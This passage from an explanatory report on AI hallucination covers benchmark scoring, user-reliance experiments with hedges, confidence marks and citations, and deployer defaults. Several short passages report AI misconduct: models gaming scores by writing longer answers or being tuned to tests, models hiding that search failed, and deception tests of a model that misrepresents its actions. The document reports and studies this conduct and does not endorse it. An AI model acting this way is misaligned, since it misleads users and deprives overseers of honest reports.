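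Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before even though they haven't become worse. The newest standings, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones.

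Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it treats the net score as a measure of hallucination alone. Argon does not have one of the three best net scores, which implies that it answered less than half of the questions correctly. The drop in its hallucination rate from 15% to 4% is not evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. Even scores on the old version are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests in August, including this one, and reported slightly higher scores as a result.

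These figures measure recall on deliberately hard questions, without tools. A chatbot with web search should do much better on everyday questions. Across 86 models, the average difference between net scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so developers do not seem to have raised their scores by training on the public questions.

### What a single low figure can hide

In September 2026, before the change of version, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Another small model, G9v3-3B, was second at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B gave wrong answers to only 1% of the questions it failed to get right, but this does not mean that it knew much, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

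Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate when the test began, 26%, but it was right on only 16% of the questions. It must then have been wrong on about 22%, which gives it an index of about −6. A program that never answered would score 0. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model could still be useful in a product that sends the questions it declines to a search tool.

The index has the opposite weakness, since it gives that useless program a score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

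The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and abstains on 6. It then learns the answers to 3 of the questions it had declined, and nothing else changes. Its net score rises from 46 to 49, as it should. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 24/30 (80%) to 24/27 (89%), because the denominator counts only the questions it did not answer correctly, and there are now fewer of them.

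This affects a widely quoted ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The current index combines nine tests and gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If these percentages enter the total unadjusted, the imagined model earns 8.0 points from the two measures before it learns three more answers and about 7.9 afterward. Using the net score directly would avoid this drop.

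Calibration error can mislead in a different way. Humanity's Last Exam reports it beside accuracy, based on the confidence models state in their answers. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70%. A high figure does indicate overconfidence in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues use two extreme examples to show that the measure does not track hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if it is always right, even though it then never states a falsehood.

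A less extreme model that gets 20% of answers right and labels every answer "20% confident" is also perfectly calibrated. Its confidence figures do not help the user pick out the right answers, though they serve as a warning if the deployer displays them. Kalai and colleagues add that some users ignore such warnings, so withholding the answer may be better.

Benchmark results need to include at least the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that anyone can calculate the score with whatever penalty for wrong answers suits their purpose.

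### Objections to stated penalties

Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are closer to real use in this respect. A model could take account of every penalty stated in a test and still invent a birthday when a user asks for one. Open rubrics remain useful for deployers, who can put a threshold in the product's standing instructions. For a general chatbot, hiding the rule while still deducting points for errors is more informative because it measures what the model does by default. A benchmark maker can run the same questions with the rule stated and with it hidden.

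Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A single penalty ignores such differences. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected value of −3.0, but it gains 0.2 points on average under the net score. A model that performs well on such a test would guess too often for this use.

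Nor does every task need a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, accepts that an attempt that may fail is often useful in programming, but says that a model should never make up a fact. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so including SWE-bench among the ten benchmarks is weaker evidence of a harmful incentive than including a knowledge test such as GPQA. For documents, giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination is better than either a penalty or a simple mark for success. Artificial Analysis applies this rule in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, even when the work meets every other requirement.

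All of these scoring rules also handle hedging badly, since a wrong answer that begins "I would guess" may score no better than one stated as fact. Kalai and colleagues say future tests should take such wording into account. Until they do, scores that penalise errors can reward a model for not answering but do little to reward it for expressing doubt.

### Whether scores drive training

The argument about incentives also depends on scores affecting how models are built. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, but their experiment trains no models. It shows which method scores highest under each rule, but not whether developers choose methods on that basis.

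Some evidence supports the link. Olmo 3's developers used evaluations to help choose which versions to keep, and Shi and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards in training nearly eliminated abstention. But developers set those training rewards themselves and can change them without waiting for benchmark makers. Tom's Hardware also relays a Bloomberg report in which two unnamed sources suspected that Google had tuned Argon for test scores at the expense of the product. If they were right, developers may optimise for tests that penalise errors just as narrowly as for the old ones.

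Other evidence shows that developers do not simply follow accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although o4-mini had been more accurate on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even while accuracy dominated the leaderboards. Penalising errors does not guarantee caution either. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, mostly through greater knowledge, and its hallucination rate fell only modestly. Under a one-point penalty, a developer can raise the score by adding knowledge, reducing guesses or both.

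Test scores seem likely to influence training without determining it. Their influence is probably strongest when a developer compares two similar versions of a model and has no separate measure of errors. A published accuracy score can then make the more cautious version look worse.

Three of the *Nature* article's four authors worked at OpenAI, and two of those three selected the ten benchmarks. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests. An explanation that stresses the tests, many of which other organisations wrote, is convenient for OpenAI, which trained o4-mini to answer almost everything. This does not affect the proof, and anyone can check the experiment with the published code, but it is a reason to be more careful with the claim that changing the benchmarks is the main remedy.

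### What developers report

Benchmark makers do not fully control how others present their results. Jackson and colleagues note that SimpleQA suggested a score that deducts points for errors, and AA-Omniscience builds on that score. Yet Kalai and colleagues observe that SimpleQA accuracy is often used as a headline figure, contrary to its intended use, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

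Among the leading developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in its own documents, reporting a net score in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has published separate shares of errors and abstentions for some models, which let a reader calculate a net score. OpenAI's policy for model behaviour ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it gives no numbers, so any penalty above zero for wrong answers would be consistent with it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites the Intelligence Index and lists AA-Omniscience among its ten components. A reader cannot tell from the combined score that GPT-5.5 was wrong on more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions.

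Artificial Analysis publishes penalised scores whether or not developers do, and has made them more prominent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests and added AA-Omniscience. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 8% of the index and hallucination rate at 4%. The weights are now 10% and 5%. A model can now gain something on a leading index by abstaining more, but accuracy on the same questions still counts twice as much as hallucination rate.

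## How wording, warnings and citations affect what users believe

A false answer usually does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Users judge how reliable an answer seems, may check it, and then accept or reject it. Acting on a wrong answer is called overreliance. Anything that makes users more wary can also lead them to reject right answers, so a useful experiment measures both errors. To influence these decisions, product designers mainly use hedged wording, confidence marks such as percentages or colours, general warnings, and links to sources.

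### Hedged wording

In September 2023, researchers asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Three groups saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. The first group saw answers with no expression of uncertainty. The second saw some answers that began with uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The third saw some that began with impersonal uncertainty, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". All participants could search the web.

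| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 81% | 64% |
| Some first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. The overall effects of impersonal hedges were too small to be sure of. The group without AI did at least as well as any other. On questions the AI got wrong, 33% of answers were right in the group that saw AI answers without hedges, compared with 65% in the group without AI. One reason is that people with AI searched less. About 93% of answers in the group without AI drew on a web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

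When the system's answer was wrong, participants' accuracy was 44% without a hedge and 52% with a first-person hedge. When the answer was right, accuracy was 92% without the hedge and 89% with it. The differences were larger for impersonal hedges, where accuracy rose from 33% to 48% on wrong answers and fell from 95% to 83% on right ones. Accuracy on unhedged wrong answers was higher in the version with first-person hedges, so those hedges may have worked partly by making people warier of the whole system. Participants also said they would be less willing to use that version, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid it.

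The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, and its hedges did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong. Users might reject fewer right answers from a more accurate product with better-placed hedges. But participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that carried a first-person hedge.

The exact phrase matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which found that human raters mark down doubt, also measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced in different ways:

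| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, readers relied on "most likely" answers at least as often as on "I am sure" answers. A developer could train a model to add phrases like "most likely" and so reduce the number of errors stated without any hedge, without making readers noticeably more careful.

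### Explanations and the user's confidence

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and these affect how sure the reader becomes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

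On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' explanations conveyed little of the useful information about reliability that their internal probabilities contained.

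In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. The difference was not reliable. Training a model to write longer answers may therefore make its errors more convincing.

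Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which it did. Readers' estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to the exam questions, for which they had only their own knowledge to fall back on, did not. Across these experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Participants in the medical experiment, who could search the web, did better when the AI hedged. A warning that an answer is doubtful seems to improve decisions mainly when the user has another source to check.

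*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how explanations affect decisions. The study asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without links. When there were no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers by 11 percentage points and with its wrong answers by about 5.

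Contradictions in an explanation can also help readers notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, a model that learns to write more coherently without becoming more accurate will remove a clue that helps readers spot errors.

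### Percentages, bars and coloured words

A deployer can show confidence outside the text, as a percentage, a bar or shading. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 US adults who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. Every group saw the same model answers. One group saw them with no uncertainty display. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the model had supplied that score when asked. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The last group saw red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

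None of the displays made participants more accurate. They answered 66% of the questions correctly without marks and 62–65% with them, and chance could explain all the differences. In every group, participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram did not affect agreement, but participants who saw it opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The single score did not reduce agreement or checking, but it made participants less confident in their final answers.

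Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for participants to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. A less favourable explanation is that the diagram made participants feel the answer had already been checked. Accuracy did not improve, so the experiment gives little support to the first explanation. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of how the scores were produced, because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty.

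Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied simpler marks with a much larger sample in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots carried a high or low confidence mark, assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

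On a five-point accuracy scale, participants gave answers with high marks an average of 3.77 and answers with low marks 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were the same 3.77 and 3.62. The two effects did not measurably interact, so a wrong answer with a high mark looked about as accurate as a right answer with a low mark. Both effects were small, and ratings with a mark often did not differ from ratings without one. Participants initially trusted percentages slightly less than plain "high" or "low" labels.

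After the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer affected their trust. Trust fell by about 1.4 points when the answer was wrong. A high mark was associated with a larger fall, perhaps partly because trust started higher. Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be safer to err towards low marks. The participants rated a picture of someone else's conversation and made no decision of their own, so the experiment measured impressions rather than overreliance.

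People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A person who reads "85%" as a completed check will probably do less checking than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error, even if the number is accurate.

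### Why the estimate behind the mark has to be good

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a user accepts every answer marked "high confidence" and checks the rest. The result depends on how the marks relate to the truth:

| Marks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 high marks, mostly on right answers | 48 | 12 | 40 |
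| 60 high marks, placed at random | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| High marks on everything | 60 | 40 | 0 |

With random marks, the user makes the same 40 checks as with good ones but misses twice as many errors. If every mark is high, the user accepts all the errors and has a reason to stop looking for them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, high marks made wrong answers look more accurate too, which shows that this is a practical risk.

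The number on the mark must also be correct. In the first row, 80% of the answers with a high mark are right. A user for whom an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good should act only above 90%. If the display says "95%", she will act, and the expected value of each answer is

0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.0

A user who sees an answer marked "80% confident" will know to check it. Confidence marks therefore have to separate right answers from wrong ones, so that users know which answers to check, and they have to be calibrated, so that users can weigh the chance of error against what is at stake.

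Many models fail on both counts if a deployer simply asks them to state their confidence as a number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Training with calibration rewards can produce much better figures, but these become less reliable on new subjects, so a deployer would need to test them on its own customers' questions before displaying them.

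### General warnings

Most chatbot pages carry a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add and requires no estimate of confidence. Because it is the same for every answer, it cannot show users which answers to doubt. It can only lower trust in all of them, which reduces both overreliance and justified reliance, or prompt users to check more often.

There is some evidence that warnings can work. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and others in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In Villavicencio and colleagues' own study, many participants, including some who saw no confidence marks, said they checked answers because they knew, often from experience, that AI makes mistakes. But the researchers also observe that people frequently accept wrong answers without scrutiny even though every major platform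 displays a warning.

A warning may be less effective when people think it protects the company rather than them. In the 2023 medical experiment, a few participants thought the AI hedged to avoid responsibility or because its makers had forbidden it to give medical advice. Someone who interprets a warning that way has little reason to doubt the particular answer it accompanies.

Warnings can also appear inside the answer, and in medicine these have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with one fell with each year of release:

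| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 none |

The earliest figure comes from only one model, and the 2024 average combines developers with very different rates. In 2025, rates were low for all four models tested. Over the whole period, disclaimers were least common in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%, where a wrong dose can do serious harm.

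Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The second figure does not fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, so the average for the four 2025 models must have been about 10%. Models with better diagnostic accuracy tended to include fewer disclaimers. A developer might consider that reasonable because errors are rarer, but a patient who does receive a wrong answer is less likely to see a disclaimer with it.

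The study shows that developers' models largely stopped stating that they are not doctors, but it did not test whether patients had ever heeded that warning. It did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to patients. The study used the models' programming interfaces, so it also missed any notices that companies add to their own websites.

### Linked citations

Unlike a hedge or a score, a link gives the user a way to find the right answer. In the experiment with the imaginary chatbot Theta, links were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones:

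| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Participants accepted wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. The rates themselves are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, and the differences between rows matter more. Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. But real chatbots usually give an explanation too, and when participants saw both, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. Adding links to an explanation still reduced overreliance by about 6 points.

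Each of the 308 participants had links on four questions, but they opened a source only about 26% of the time. Of the participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The link itself may not account for the whole difference, because people who open links may be more careful in general. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question.

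The mere presence of links made participants more confident. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and some wrote that links made Theta's answers more credible. A person who never opens the links may become more confident without seeing any evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier experiments, in which links could reduce overreliance even though few people inspected the evidence.

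People's reports of checking sources are a poor guide to whether they do it. In the 2023 medical experiment, participants who saw AI answers reported using the linked sources on 64–72% of the questions but opened a link on only 31–35%. Some may have read only the titles. One participant wrote of assuming an answer was right if a link's title matched it.

These results also depend on the sources being good. Kim and colleagues looked over the links they used and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. They cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines in which inaccurate sources and unsupported statements were frequent, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. Warren and colleagues interviewed someone who had followed a chatbot's links to websites that did not exist. A broken link may alert the user, as it did for some participants in the experiment on confidence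 displays. It is harder to notice when a real page does not support the claim, because the user has to read it.

Hedges and citations may work better together. A preliminary experiment varied whether an answer contained a hedge and whether its citation matched its content. Hedges made participants check citations more often and made them less likely to adopt answers with mismatched citations, but had little effect on whether they adopted answers with matching ones. Designers would want this result, since the hedge prompts users to check the source and they can then use it to judge the answer. The result still needs confirmation in a larger study.

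Design can also make claims easier to check. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred a panel that opened within the chat and showed the passage behind each claim. In the invented example of the online shop, a link to the returns page would have helped only a customer willing to read the page and notice that it gave no deadline. An extract from the page beside "60 days" would have made the missing deadline easier to notice.

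### Checking in everyday use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid participants answering questions they did not choose. They have little to lose from a wrong answer, which may make them careless, but they also know they are being tested and often have links and a search box in front of them. Real users care about the answer and may know more about the subject, but they are often in a hurry.

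In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Respondents probably overstated how much they check, given the gap between reported and actual link use.

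*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users did in 489,283 real exchanges, mostly with ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots. In about 369,000 of these, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those chatbot answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. The records do not preserve everything on the screen, so some users will have seen source buttons that are missing from the data. Even so, the chatbots often referred to evidence without giving the user an address to look it up.

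Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers and carried on without objecting to the rest. This figure does not measure overreliance, because the researchers did not assess accuracy and many of the accepted answers were presumably right. The records also do not show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere. A language model categorised the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as checking or challenging.

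Users generally checked and disputed answers more often when chatbots expressed uncertainty. Across the whole dataset, this was also the only feature linked more strongly to checking than to disputing, though the difference was small. The difference appeared in technical help, where users can often ask a follow-up question and try the result. Biswas and Lin could not assign the hedges at random, so chatbots may have hedged on questions where users would have queried the answer anyway.

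In the checking they observed, users questioned the chatbot itself, asking "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?". Asking for a source can lead to a document the user can read, but asking for reassurance only gets another answer from the same chatbot, which may repeat the error just as confidently.

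## Default settings chosen by developers and deployers

Default settings determine whether a chatbot searches the web, how much work it does on a question and how long its answers are. Most users seem to leave them alone. OpenAI ran its safety tests for an August update of ChatGPT at the lowest reasoning settings because these cover "the vast majority of usage" (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). Some users have no choice, since the update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for effort, while free users got a new default model.

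A developer sets the defaults in its own chatbot, but a company that builds a product through the developer's programming interface (API) makes many of these choices itself. The party that sets a default is often not the one harmed by the resulting errors. If the online shop in the invented example turns off document lookup to make replies faster, the customer who reads "60 days" misses the refund.

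### Web search and document retrieval

A product with retrieval searches for relevant web pages or documents and adds passages from them to the model's input before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many API requests do not use it. The same model may therefore make more errors in another company's product than in OpenAI's own.

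OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model both ways. Another model split each answer into factual claims and checked them on the web. The shares of wrong claims come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Questions about | Wrong claims without search | Wrong claims with search |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
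| Particular people, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| The lives of notable people | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed nearly three quarters of the errors in biographies but only about a third of the errors about concepts. This fits the theory that pretraining leaves models least reliable on rare, arbitrary facts such as dates. The older o3 made more than five times as many errors as GPT-5, both with and without search. On average, GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with search, so a deployer's choice of model can affect the number of errors more than its choice about search.

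The same model made more errors on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. With search on, 4.5% of its claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. These rates depend on an automatic grader, which agreed with human checkers about 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed.

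In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged for errors. Those conversations were unusually hard, so the results don't show how often either model makes errors in everyday use.

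### Claims that no source contains

Retrieval gives the model text but does not restrict its answers to that text. If the passages lack the answer, the model may fill the gap from its training, and the reply will look as if it came from the documents. The shop's assistant did this when it read a returns page that listed no deadline and answered "60 days".

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models on ten questions of each of several kinds. Without instructions about abstaining, GPT-4o-mini answered when it should have declined in the following numbers of cases:

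| What the model received | Unsupported answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No text, or text without the answer | 1 |
| Text on the right topic but without the answer | 3 |
| A question it could not answer and a demand for a confident reply | 5 |
| Two sources that contradicted each other | 10 |

An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced all four numbers to zero, but the model also declined one of ten questions that the text did answer. The samples are far too small to give reliable rates. Still, when sources contradicted each other, the model picked one and ignored the other. Links would not reveal this weakness, because a user who followed a link to the chosen source would find the claim confirmed.

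A deployer can also check answers with separate software. Hintsanen's version computes a "support deficit",

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The software blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. It let through every correct answer to the answerable questions but missed seven of the ten contradictions. When GPT-4o-mini settled on one source, it did so consistently and used that source's words. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a deficit of 0.54, just under the cutoff. The last measure is especially weak, because an answer can share many words with a document that does not support it.

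Sometimes the search fails. When OpenAI made every call to the browsing tool return an error, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading reply 9.1% of the time. In a similar test at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that search was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who knows that the product normally searches may then mistake a guess for something the chatbot looked up. Courts have also considered errors in search products, as in a Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews.

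### Reasoning effort and automatic routing

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate working a reasoning model produces before it replies. Performance varies enough with effort that OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

With GPT-5, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each conversation. The router based its choice on the complexity of the request, whether it needed tools and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, but also on which responses users preferred and when they switched models. The last two signals miss any error that the user did not notice. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handled their requests.

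On typical ChatGPT prompts with search on, the two main models compared as follows:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (slower) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main (faster) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The faster model's responses were more than twice as likely to contain a major error. In practice, routing should increase major errors by less than this, provided the router sends the faster model mostly easy questions.

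A smaller model can make fewer confident errors than a larger one. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong. A user moved to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of the same questions, would get fewer wrong answers but less than half as many correct ones.

Developers sometimes report error rates measured at settings other than the ones most people use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, measured at maximum reasoning effort with search on. A deployer that reduces the effort or turns off search to save money may not get the same improvement.

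Error rates can also depend on what a user pays. Compared with the previous default, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably the new default for free users, did as well on medical, legal and financial questions but reduced error rates by only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI's later results are more encouraging for people who keep the fast setting, because Astra's advantage over Sol was particularly large at very low reasoning effort.

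### Answer length

Training determines how long a model's answers usually are, but a deployer can set a limit or instruct the model to be brief. Longer answers can reduce some errors, but they also contain more claims that could be false. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has about an 18% chance.

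In 2025, Giskard, a company that tests AI models, reported that instructions to answer briefly made most of the models it tested less factually reliable. A likely reason is that adding a caveat or correcting a user's mistaken assumption takes extra words. Developers usually charge deployers by the amount of text, so a deployer that asks for short answers to save money may lose caveats as well as padding.

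Tests can push developers towards longer answers. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gives points for each useful element in an answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can raise its score by writing more. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length, and on the version for clinicians the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 3,818 characters, falls from 57.2 to 51.8, while Astra, whose answers averaged 3,185, falls from 68.2 to 64.7. Without the deduction, a developer could improve its score by adding the kind of text that makes readers more confident in an answer even when the answer is wrong.

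### The deployer's standing instructions

A deployer can encourage guessing without meaning to. Many products need answers in a fixed format that other software can read, and the format may leave no room for "I don't know". OpenAI gave its models questions about images that it had removed and measured how often they answered anyway:

| Instructions about the format | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
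| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the strict format instruction over abstaining. The same format had made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so a deployer could have tested its instructions, found them harmless and then received many more invented answers after moving to the newer model. Both companies contributed to that result. The deployer could have prevented much of it by allowing a value such as "unknown", and the developer could have done so by training the model to abstain even when the format discouraged it.

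OpenAI's own products include a standard instruction meant to stop models from misrepresenting what they have done. OpenAI left this instruction out when testing Astra for deception, to see how the model behaved without it. Other companies that build on Astra presumably have to write their own version. But instructions cannot replace good training. After trying to make an earlier model flatter users less, OpenAI noted that standing instructions are easy to change but affect a model's output less than post-training does.

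They can still change abstention considerably. The experiment by Zong and colleagues, published in April 2026, included several prompts for GPT-5 mini besides the two compared earlier. The full prompt combined a confidence rating, payoffs and principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Their rates imply these results for every 100 PopQA questions:

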